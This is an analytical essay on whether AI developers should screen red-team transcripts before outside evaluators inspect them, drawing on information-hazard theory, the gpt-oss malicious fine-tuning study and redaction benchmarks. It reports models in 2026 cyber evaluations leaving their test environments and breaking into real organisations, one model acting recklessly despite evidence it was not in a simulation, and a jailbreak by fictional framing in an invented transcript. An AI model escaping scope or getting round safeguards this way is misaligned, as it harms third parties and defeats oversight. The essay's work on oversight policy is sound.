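In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) distinguish independent learning, where information arrives whether or not the planner develops the land, from dependent learning, where only development produces it. In their example of dependent learning, an oil company off the California coast may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. By contrast, biologists can study the medicinal value of plants on a site before anyone builds there. Fisher and Hanemann think independent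 learning is often more realistic, but accept that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development.

Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, similarly concludes that the usual reason for caution about genetically modified organisms can disappear if the only way to learn about their effects is to release some.

Developers and outside evaluators can disagree about whether learning depends on outside access. If the developer's own staff can find every hazard and every flaw in the tests, it doesn't, and the evaluators can wait. If outsiders notice things that staff miss, some of the information will be available only after they have looked. But they can look without irreversible disclosure. Fisher and Hanemann point out that the conclusion depends on how much development it takes to get the information. A few evaluators on the developer's premises might find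 most of what a thousand members of the public would find, with much less risk of a leak.

Delay can also make evaluators' findings less useful. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments* suggests asking how far acting later could still bring similar benefits with similarly little harm, and warns that a window of opportunity may close. A launch closes one such window. An evaluator who finds a serious fault a week after launch can still help to fix it, but can no longer help the developer decide whether to launch. But if the launch can wait, the developer's screening need not reduce the time evaluators have before it.

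Harm during the delay may also be irreversible. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* recommends that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm pay to keep the option of preventing it later, but adds that sometimes every available choice risks such harm. A model in public use could help someone commit a crime that no later report would undo. Even a model without customers can do damage, as happened when agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. If evaluators could have prevented an incident by reading the evidence sooner, the developer can't justify the delay by the risk of a leak alone.

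Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher's explanation that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which one then balances against the costs in the usual way. Arrow and Fisher never claimed that irreversibility settles a decision.

### The unilateralist's curse

The argument so far has considered one decision-maker, but outside access gives several people the chance to disclose the material, and only one of them needs to misjudge it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies situations in which each member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. The members all want what is best for everyone, but they judge the action's value separately and make mistakes. The most optimistic member's judgment determines whether the action is taken, so the group acts too often.

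The paper gives the hydrogen bomb as an example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

In the mathematical model, the action has a true value V*, and each of N people estimates it with a random error. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that one person judges a harmful action to be beneficial is p = 1 − F(−V*). The chance that at least one of them does so is P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

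If ten evaluators hold a hazardous file, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes it is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). With twenty evaluators, the chance is about 64%.

These figures assume that the errors are independent. Evaluators who trained in the same field and read the same guidance would tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten always erred together, the chance would stay at 5%. The calculation also assumes that each person acts on their own judgment and ignores any contract, but real evaluators risk lawsuits and losing future access if they publish without permission.

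The danger also depends on what each holder can disclose. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a scientist mentions a dangerous virus at a conference and the details soon become widely known. An evaluator could reveal a hacking technique in the same way after reading about it on a locked laptop. But nobody can recite a model's weights from memory, so evaluators who only query a model can't publish it, however badly they misjudge the risk.

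Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone. One way is to require a higher estimated value before acting. If the values of possible actions and the errors in estimating them both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, two people should each act only when their estimate exceeds 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1.

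Another method is to give one party the decision. In the paper's joking example, letting the tallest person decide would remove the curse, though it wouldn't protect the group from that person's errors. A developer's right to approve reports works much the same way and has the same weakness, since the company may misjudge a report or have commercial reasons to suppress it. A majority vote does better in the model because a single unusual estimate can't determine the result. The paper also describes how, after two studies that some people thought could aid bioweapons development, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen for especially dangerous papers and ask outside experts for advice about publishing them.

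All of these remedies apply to the decision to publish. They give a reason for a review before publication, by the developer or someone else, but they don't show that the developer should remove evidence before a small group inspects it.

Vetoes create the opposite problem. If a safe and useful report needs the consent of ten parties, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, the chance that at least one blocks it is again about 40%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. A system that requires approval from the developer, its partners and several government departments could therefore keep too much secret even if everyone acts in good faith.

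Some critics reject the advice to conform. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* draws on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that universal conformity might not have improved history. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have opposed it. But they suggest that successful rebels may be easier to remember, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, so the curse happened to offset this. If contracts and career concerns already strongly discourage evaluators from speaking today, the same applies to them, and more conformity would make things worse.

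### The release of gpt-oss

The curse can affect developers as well as evaluators, because any company with a capable model can publish its weights even if its competitors think this is unwise. OpenAI did so in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Because it wouldn't be able to reverse the release, OpenAI first tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model.

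In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's refusal rate, the usual measure in earlier open releases, is a poor guide to how the model will behave after attackers modify it. They therefore used OpenAI's own training methods to modify the model as an attacker would, which they call malicious fine-tuning. Their imagined attacker had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

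The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused them. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols that OpenAI's o3 had inserted errors into. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles.

The biology training had a substantial effect, partly because the model no longer refused. But the altered model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by one point, and remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols. In SecureBio's tests, it performed about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

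The cybersecurity training achieved little. Without hints, the model completed none of five simulated network attacks. The researchers estimated that it would take 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level set. That many attempts might be feasible for an attacker who can practise offline, but would probably deter one trying to stay hidden on a live system. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field.

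OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what people could already download. At first it compared gpt-oss mainly with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, but two more open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, appeared during the work. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the altered gpt-oss. Waiting had produced useful information, as the economists' theory requires, but it showed that other companies had already taken the irreversible step. Wallace and colleagues didn't maliciously fine-tune the rival models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and therefore overestimated how much gpt-oss would add.

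This comparison has a weakness, which the researchers acknowledge. If each developer checks only that its model is at most slightly riskier than the last open release, small increases could eventually make open models very dangerous. The researchers therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well.

The tests may also have missed something, because Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and didn't restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. An attacker has no deadline, and can apply training methods invented later to weights downloaded in August 2025.

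Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They received an early draft of the paper and non-public details of the training data, and could question the researchers for an hour. According to METR, they also received transcripts from an earlier malicious fine-tuning experiment on another OpenAI model, o4-mini. Outsiders therefore saw potentially hazardous material before OpenAI made its irreversible decision. OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from the reviewers and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked urgent.

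METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. It paid particular attention to ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not exceeded the expert baseline, so its result could have decided whether a model was classified as High. OpenAI corrected a version of the test that had overestimated performance, reran all the models, and added the protocols with inserted errors to the training data. METR considered five of the urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth partly addressed.

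For the review, OpenAI accepted only recommendations that concerned bringing out or measuring dangerous abilities, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out by OpenAI within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI also did not ask it to consider an actor with more resources than the imagined attacker, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result for others to build on.

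METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and published versions of the paper. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The recommendation that OpenAI partly addressed was for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. METR wanted OpenAI to explain its criteria, though OpenAI had not asked METR to judge whether they were valid. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not disclose them or the reasons for them. METR could therefore comment on how OpenAI had measured the model's abilities, but could not tell what result would have stopped the release.

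## Hazardous information in red-team data

Screening can make documents less dangerous, but the developer has to find and remove the hazardous passages while keeping the evidence that an outside evaluator needs. How well this works depends on what the records contain.

### Types of information hazard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011) and applied it to harmful truths that might spread as well as those that already have. His list of about thirty types includes hazards as different as weapons blueprints and spoiled football results, and only a few types matter for red-team data.

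A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can come from a general idea without details, such as Bostrom's example of using fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs. An attention hazard arises when someone points out an especially dangerous possibility, even one already in print, because this saves an attacker from searching through countless options.

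A developer that deletes a temperature from a laboratory protocol may remove a data hazard but leave the idea behind the protocol intact. Conspicuous deletions can also attract attention. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, citing *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Bostrom also classifies hazards by who gets hurt. Information that strengthens an attacker is an enemy hazard, and information that lets a competitor copy a firm's methods is an intellectual property hazard. An embarrassment hazard is a risk to someone's feelings or reputation. A recipe for a toxin, a training method and a transcript that makes the developer look careless could each fit one of these descriptions. So calling a passage an information hazard doesn't show that the public would benefit from keeping it secret. Bostrom observes that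 policies to restrict information have often served special interests.

### What the records contain

| Material | Whom a leak could harm | Does a fix end the danger? | Whom secrecy protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical detail | The public | Rarely | The public |
| Software flaws and working exploits | Users of the software | Mostly, once they install an update | The public, until then |
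| Methods for defeating safeguards | Victims of whatever the model then helps with; the developer | Often, if the model runs only on the developer's servers | Both |
| Personal data | The people concerned | Sometimes: they can change a password but not a medical history | Those people |
| Unlawful content, such as child sexual abuse material | The victims | No | The victims |
| Held-out test questions | Anyone who relies on later scores | Only if somebody writes new questions | The public and the evaluator |
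| Trade secrets | The company | No, but their value fades as competitors catch up | Mainly the company |

A single passage can contain several kinds of hazardous information. For example, a chain of thought might include a step in making a toxin, the wording that got past the model's refusals, and clues to how the developer trained the model.

A jailbreak prompt that the developer has blocked on its own servers might still work on a competitor's model, or on downloaded weights that the developer can't update.

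In many countries it is a crime merely to possess child sexual abuse material, so an evaluator may be unable to accept files containing it, however secure the arrangements are.

Held-out test questions are unusual because the evaluator may need to keep them from the developer. A model trained on the questions can score well without having the skill they test. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the first joint guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, notes that evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping the questions or answers private.

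Companies often have both commercial and public-interest reasons for secrecy. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, recommends keeping specific training data private because of "misuse risks, proprietary concerns, and attention hazards". An evaluator who learns only that a passage was "sensitive" can't tell which of these reasons applied. The difference matters because a confidentiality agreement might be enough to protect a training method, but few people would rely on one to protect a recipe for a weapon.

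There is also a reasonable case for sparing staff some embarrassment. Bostrom cites a study of the committee that sets American interest rates, which found that publishing detailed transcripts stifled dissent and seemed to make the debate worse. Safety staff, too, might write less candidly if they expected outsiders to read every message. But the study was about publication, and a few evaluators reading in confidence would presumably have a weaker effect.

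### How screening works

Suppose a developer has to prepare 1,000 transcripts for outsiders. Its staff or software first label each passage by the type and severity of the hazard it contains.

For biology, the developer could borrow the labeling scheme from SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. BioTIER tests whether models refuse the right questions, using 542 prompts written by fifteen PhD-level experts. Models should refuse 249 of the prompts for everyone, answer 149 only for verified researchers, and always answer the other 144. The middle category is useful here because a passage that is too dangerous for the public may be suitable for a vetted biologist.

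Labels like these don't measure how much a leak would add to what attackers can already get. According to SecureBio, the best-scoring open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts, and open models are about four months behind closed ones. Some answers in a secret transcript may be available from a model that anyone can download. The transcript could still create an attention hazard by showing which answers an expert considered useful.

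Next, the screener decides what to do with each hazardous passage. Deleting it is safest. Replacing the name of a pathogen with a general description keeps more of the meaning, and a summary can report a result without the method. But an evaluator who receives only a summary has to trust whoever wrote it. (Scientists and officials faced a similar choice in 2011 and 2012, when they argued over whether journals should print the full methods of two influenza papers.)

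The developer then decides who gets which version. The Frontier Model Forum proposes three tiers of disclosure for biological safety tests. The public would get the research question, the general method, the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted networks, which might include government agencies, researchers and other developers, would also get detailed methods and full descriptions of how an attack might work. Specific vulnerabilities and private datasets would go only to those who need them for a decision. This last group can include evaluators, so the proposal doesn't imply that they should work from the public version.

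Developers could share a vulnerability more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. The tier can also depend on the result. A report would normally name the model it tested, but not if the test revealed a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. This precaution is sensible, but it means the public learns least about the most serious results. The Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since there should be less to hide and outsiders need the details to check the claim.

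The developer should record every cut, with its location, length, category and reason. An evaluator might notice from this record that the screener had cut 40 passages from tests on one family of viruses and hardly any elsewhere, and could ask for another reviewer to check those cuts. The record needs protection too, because an attacker could use it to find the most dangerous passages.

### How screening goes wrong

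A screener can let hazardous material through or remove harmless material that an evaluator needed. In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) measured both errors on 514 texts, most of them emails from the energy company Enron or from Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state. They broke the texts into 8,053 propositions, the smallest pieces of information that a reader could infer, and wrote security policies that classed some propositions as sensitive. Eleven language models redacted the texts, and another model checked which propositions a reader could still infer.

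When the models masked sensitive words and phrases, they removed between 36% and 52% of the sensitive propositions and kept between 73% and 85% of the harmless ones. Rewriting the text removed more of both. GPT-5-mini achieved the best security score by rewriting each text twice, which removed 80.9% of the sensitive propositions but kept only 37.6% of the harmless ones. Newer models may do better, and emails differ from red-team transcripts, but the results suggest that blacking out dangerous words may leave much of the hazard in place, while rewriting whole passages may destroy most of the evidence.

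The choice of filter can greatly affect how much data is removed. *A Biosecurity Agent* (2025) describes three increasingly broad filters for a collection of scientific papers about coronaviruses. The narrowest removed 0.46% of the collection and the broadest 70.40%.

The same project also tested filters that guard a model while people use it. The best-balanced filter caught 60% of hazardous items and wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless ones. Of its flags, 90% were correct, which implies that about half of the test items were hazardous. The hazardous share of a developer's records could be much lower. If 20 of 1,000 passages were hazardous, a filter with the same error rates would catch 12, miss eight and flag about 66 harmless ones. Only about 15% of its flags would then be correct, so a person would have to check them before anyone cut the text.

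Hazards are harder to spot when they look like ordinary research. In *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, Wintermute, Watson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 routine biology tasks and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a biosecurity hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and supporting software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Refusing a task differs from screening a document, but both depend on recognising the hazard.

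The BioTIER results are more encouraging about harmless material. Almost all of the 52 models answered almost every harmless prompt, and the lowest score was 75%. This may be because the prompts were questions rather than research tasks with a hidden purpose. But the wrongful refusals mostly involved questions close to dangerous topics, and red-team testers spend much of their time asking such questions. Screening is therefore likely to produce more mistakes on red-team transcripts than on ordinary biology.

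People disagree about borderline cases too. For *RedactionBench* (2026), Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues had 85 people redact personal information from documents. Their choices matched the researchers' labels for 89.4% of mandatory redactions and 94.1% of safe text, but for only 47.7% of the information whose sensitivity depended on context. Specialists judging virology or hacking might agree more often, but two honest reviewers could still redact the same transcript quite differently. An evaluator who finds a strange redaction shouldn't assume the developer is hiding something.

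### An invented transcript

Suppose a developer claims that its public model doesn't give novices useful help with dangerous viruses, and shows an outside evaluator one transcript from its own tests. The transcript begins with the tester's name, the checkpoint and a note that refusals and classifiers were on. The tester asks a question from a private test set, and the model refuses twice. Then the tester puts the question inside a fictional story. The model writes in its chain of thought that this is probably a safety test, but answers with a nine-step protocol for growing a named virus. A virologist notes that seven steps are correct and that one of the two mistakes would ruin the experiment. The transcript ends with a note that the classifier didn't react.

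The developer can cut the tester's name without affecting any conclusion about the model. It can usually replace the virus's name with a risk category and delete the quantities and temperatures, as long as the evaluator accepts the virologist's assessment.

Other cuts would change what the evaluator could conclude. Without the settings, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the test used the public model or a version with safeguards off. Removing the two refusals would make the safeguards look weaker than they were, while removing the record that the classifier flagged nothing would make them look stronger. The model's remark about a safety test also has to stay, because the model might behave differently with a real user.

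Whether the developer can remove the protocol from the transcript depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The transcript supports the developer's claim only if the mistake would ruin the experiment and a novice couldn't easily correct it. An evaluator who doubts this needs to see all nine steps and have another virologist read them. Similarly, the words "fictional story" are enough to report that a jailbreak worked, but an evaluator who wants to test the developer's fix needs the jailbreak's exact wording. The developer therefore can't screen the transcript well without knowing the evaluator's questions, some of which the evaluator will think of only after reading it.

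A general accuracy score might miss this problem. Suppose the transcript contains 20 propositions, five of them hazardous, and the screener removes those five and one other. By the measure that Jeon and colleagues use, the screener has removed all the sensitive information and kept 93% of the rest. But if the sixth proposition removed was the line about the classifier, the evaluator has lost the evidence that a safeguard failed. The transcript may also still be hazardous, since a virologist could perhaps work out the virus's name from the equipment and the remaining steps.

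### What evaluators should share

Governments have not settled this question either. NAAIMES, the network that wrote the joint guidance, includes the European Union and nine countries, among them Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarised the members' views in February 2026. They agreed that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable, but left open what information evaluators should share, because disclosing methods can help others reproduce a worrying ability.

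The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government's innovation department (ISED), recommends maximum transparency as the default. Evaluators should explain why and how they ran a test, which version of the model they tested, how uncertain the results are, and whether they have any conflicts of interest. They should withhold datasets that contain dangerous information, findings from adversarial tests that would help malicious people, and test questions that might end up in training data.

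When evaluators withhold a dataset, the institute wants them to describe how they made and checked it, and perhaps to provide synthetic examples. It also distinguishes between audiences. Evaluators might publicly report only that a jailbreak worked, and send the full method to the developer or a government institute through a secure channel.

This advice covers what evaluators should pass on, so it doesn't directly address whether a developer should cut material before evaluators read it. Its reasoning does support showing trusted evaluators more than the public sees. The hardest decisions still require working out, case by case, what a reader could infer, and the institute acknowledges that evaluators haven't agreed on how much of a test set to hold back.

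The network met again in Seoul in July. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presented the Canadian post as "a case for maximum transparency", but the network's joint guidance explicitly excludes red-team testing, so it provides no common rule for red-team records, which are the hardest to share.

SecureBio has published more specific rules for its own reports. It withholds biological information that falls within the two restricted BioTIER sets or that it judges hazardous after consulting academics, civil society groups and governments. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information for SecureBio to redact, but they may not remove results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. SecureBio states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

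That statement is easy to provide and gives readers the most important information about the cuts, although they have to trust SecureBio that it is true. SecureBio also wrote the BioTIER list, and a new hazard may not resemble anything on it, so the consultation matters a great deal. SecureBio has less reason than a developer to hide bad results because it doesn't sell the model, but it does rely on developers for future access.

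### Hazards that evaluators create

Evaluators also produce hazardous material. The Canadian institute notes that effective tests may need detailed questions and answers about making weapons or conducting cyberattacks. SecureBio asks developers for versions of their models without safety filters or refusal training, and every dangerous answer these versions give is new red-team data. An evaluator may also discover a jailbreak the developer has never seen.

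The developer could log the answers if the model runs on its servers. But it wouldn't necessarily see the evaluator's scoring notes or the methods the evaluator developed elsewhere, and the evaluator has good reasons not to share everything. SecureBio keeps some tasks from all outside parties and regularly compares models' scores on these tasks with their scores on the others. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have trained on them. For its other private tests, SecureBio doesn't give developers the solutions, and it reports only summary statistics so that they can't train a model to pass particular tasks.

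A developer that screened the evaluator's own hazardous files would learn what the test contains. The evaluator therefore has to label, store and redact those files itself. A thief could steal them from the evaluator's computers even if the developer had removed every dangerous passage from the records it supplied.

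## Arguments for and against developer-first review

Even if every leak could be undone, developers would have reasons to review their records before outsiders do. A company knows how it built its model and what its testers were trying to achieve, so it should be better than an outsider at recognising a dangerous passage. Reviewing first also lets it fix a fault before anyone else learns of it. It may have legal duties to people whose personal data or secrets appear in the records, and giving an evaluator access doesn't end those duties. If something goes wrong, legislators, courts and customers will blame the developer, so it can reasonably claim the right to decide what to release.

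Critics dispute each of these points. Much of the evidence on both sides comes from 2026, when several outside tests went wrong and developers had to use their own files to work out what had happened.

### The industry's position

In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum described its members' practice in a report on outside assessments, part of its series *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. The Forum says such assessments complement a developer's own safety work but don't replace it, because internal teams have "deep knowledge of their systems and development processes". It says evaluators should receive "only the minimum information necessary", and developers should protect training data and weights in particular. Evaluators must also show that they can handle privileged access responsibly before they receive it.

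There are practical reasons for this caution. According to the Forum, few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and there are no technical standards for making their results comparable. To repeat a developer's test exactly, an evaluator may also need techniques or infrastructure that the developer can't safely share.

The Forum doesn't explicitly say that screening must come before inspection. But someone has to decide what the minimum is, and that would probably be the developer, since it holds the files.

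Parts of the same report support the critics. The Forum considers reviews of test methods most valuable early on, while the developer can still change the tests. It reports that outsiders who repeat a developer's tests often find subtle but important problems. It also wants reviewers of a safety argument to look for selective use of favourable data, which they can hardly do if they see only data the developer selected.

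### Accidents in outside tests

Evaluators often measure hacking ability with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. The cybersecurity evaluator Irregular ran such exercises on models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Some of the simulated networks were connected to the internet when they should not have been, and models from all four companies got into the systems of real organisations.

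Anthropic was the first to disclose its cases, on 30 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three models had reached three organisations, the earliest in April. In the worst case, a model got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. The models were running without the usual cyber safeguards, and Anthropic had told them they had no internet access. It attributed the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular. It said both companies could have checked the routes to the internet beforehand, monitored the tests live and read more of the transcripts. It promised to approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

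Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that one of its models had broken into a real website, which happened to share a name with the exercise's fictional target. OpenAI (2026) made this public on 4 August.

Meta confirmed its case to Fortune (2026) in early August, after The Information had reported it. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed the internet access on a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular told NPR (2026) that the incident was of the same nature as Anthropic's. Meta wouldn't give NPR more detail about what its model had done.

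Google's case took the longest to become public. Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, and Irregular says it told all the affected developers about the problem in late July. Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google said that Gemini had stopped itself each time before doing further damage, and that no announcement had been needed because the safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

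A test by the UK AI Security Institute went wrong in a different way. The institute had deliberately given models internet access so that they would work more like real attackers, but hadn't told them how they were allowed to use it. It identified 19 events in which models went beyond the agreed scope. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. The test began on 25 July, and security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July. OpenAI reports that the institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

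These accidents are good evidence that outside testing carries its own risks, but weaker evidence that outsiders are more dangerous than insiders. The Hugging Face hack began in OpenAI's own internal evaluation, in an environment the company described as highly isolated. Anthropic later found that its models had used misconfigurations in its internal test environments too, though without breaking into anything outside. A fair comparison would need the number of tests each side ran.

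### What developers then required

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its pre-release models, then resumed them under new conditions. It listed the conditions on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and asked every organisation that tests these models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them.

By default, tests should run in an isolated environment whose only outside connection is to the model itself, and evaluators should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for ways out of the environment beforehand, under close supervision, and confirm that the exercise has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often look for other targets. Every prompt should state what is in scope and tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that there is no internet, which may turn out to be false. A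 monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network activity live, end any run that leaves the agreed scope, and alert a person. Anthropic says it follows the same rules internally.

OpenAI had not gone as far by 4 August. It announced a review of how it identifies risky evaluations, agrees on their scope, and handles requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. The review would also cover isolation, login credentials, monitoring, the conditions for stopping a test, and incident reporting.

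None of the conditions on Anthropic's list involves removing material before an evaluator reads it, so an evaluator could meet them all and still see every answer from the model unfiltered. Removing passages from transcripts also would not have kept Irregular's networks off the internet. The conditions may still affect evaluators' independence, because when a test of a pre-release model needs internet access, Anthropic helps judge whether anyone could detect and stop a run that went astray. This gives Anthropic some say over the test's design.

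### Whether the developer knows its own records

In the Anthropic cases, the company did not know its own files well. Until the summer, it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished. Representative Casar's office complained in a letter that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught it. Anthropic started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, and had identified three incidents by the next day.

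But the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic reported in September that it had found them in August while assembling material for an investigation by METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and no further incident of similar severity turned up.

Nobody can read 481 million transcripts, so the developer knows only what its software reports, and an outside evaluator with the same software could know nearly as much. Developers can reply that their staff understand the context, such as how somebody set up a test or why a strange file name is harmless, and that Irregular, an outsider, was no more aware of the misconfiguration than Anthropic was.

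Both sides can cite the fourth incident as evidence. Anthropic found it because it was going through its files before outsiders saw them, which is what developer-first review involves. But it was preparing those files only because outsiders were going to read them.

Anthropic also changed its mind about what the transcripts meant. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which seemed to have believed that everything they attacked was part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, the model still took offensive actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about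 Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

The company's revision of its July interpretation is a stronger argument against screening than the missed transcripts are. A screener working from that interpretation could have removed as routine some of the passages that later changed the company's view.

### Repairing a fault first

The need to repair faults is a good argument for giving the developer a short head start. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and went public on 30 July, while it was still trying to reach one of them. If it had published everything on 24 July, other attackers might have used the same weaknesses before the victims could fix them.

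The danger to the victims is a reason to delay publication, but a few evaluators under a duty of confidentiality could have read the transcripts on 24 July without adding much to that danger. A developer might answer that the people who would have to brief the evaluators are also doing the repairs, which is probably true in the first days of an emergency.

Repairing a model before outsiders examine it can also destroy evidence. An evaluator who arrives after the fix can check that the new version works, but may be unable to tell how long the fault existed or why nobody noticed it. The developer can deal with this by keeping the old version and its logs, which costs little compared with the repair.

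### Legal duties and blame

Privacy law, contracts and ordinary decency can all limit what a developer shares. The transcripts from the Irregular tests concerned real companies that had not agreed to take part. In July, Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript and held back the others to protect the organisations affected. It was also discussing a review that would give METR access to all the transcripts. Its duty to the victims therefore limited what it could publish but still allowed confidential inspection.

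Before giving access, a developer has a good reason to remove information that it may not be free to show even to one trusted evaluator, such as medical details in a user's conversation. But a written rule can specify such details in advance, and an evaluator can check whether the developer followed it. The duty to protect a user's medical history doesn't justify removing other information, such as a description of how the company trained its model.

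Developers are right that they will take the blame for an evaluator's mistakes. In a letter to Meta about its incident, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called misconfigurations with testing partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties. Developers who must answer for their evaluators can fairly insist on checking the evaluators' security.

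Being blamed for incidents also gives a developer a reason to withhold information. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face hack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company in that position has to worry that any transcript it shows to outsiders could become evidence against it. Holding developers more accountable will make them more careful with dangerous files, but it also means that others can rely on them less to choose which files to show.

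### The interest in the result

In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) object that the companies racing to build the most powerful models also evaluate those models' safety and decide which failures matter and what the public hears. They note that drug companies don't have the final say on their clinical trials and that listed companies don't certify their own accounts.

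They also wrote, on 8 August, that the public knew about the hacking failures only because the companies had chosen to reveal them. This was already not quite true of Meta, and it later proved untrue of Google. These exceptions strengthen their argument, because two of the four developers confirmed their cases only after journalists had found out. Google's reason for staying silent may have been sincere, but it was still the company's own judgment that its safety checks had worked.

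Developers can reply that they have sometimes been candid even when it made them look bad. Anthropic revealed break-ins that the victims it reached had not noticed, and it judged its models more harshly in its second analysis than in its first. But outsiders can't count the incidents a company has decided not to disclose, so they can't tell from a few candid disclosures how often developers are candid.

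### Selection that evaluators can't see

The same difficulty affects evaluators who work from screened files. Suppose a developer has 1,000 transcripts, and an evaluator wants to know whether the model misbehaved in 20 of them or in none. The evaluator reads 100 and finds nothing wrong. If the evaluator picked them at random, this would happen about 12% of the time with 20 bad transcripts and every time with none, so the result should raise the evaluator's odds that there are none by a factor of about eight.

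If the developer would have removed any bad transcripts beforehand, the sample would be clean either way and the evaluator would learn nothing from it. Even if the evaluator thinks there is just a 30% chance that a developer with bad transcripts would have removed them, the probability of a clean sample despite 20 bad transcripts becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.12, or about 0.38. The same 100 transcripts then raise the odds by a factor of only 2.6.

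Developer-first review can make a model look safer than it is, even when the screener is honest. Someone who removes every transcript that contains a working hacking technique will also remove many of the transcripts in which the model behaved worst. Review also hurts an honest developer with a clean record, because the developer's evidence persuades people less than it should.

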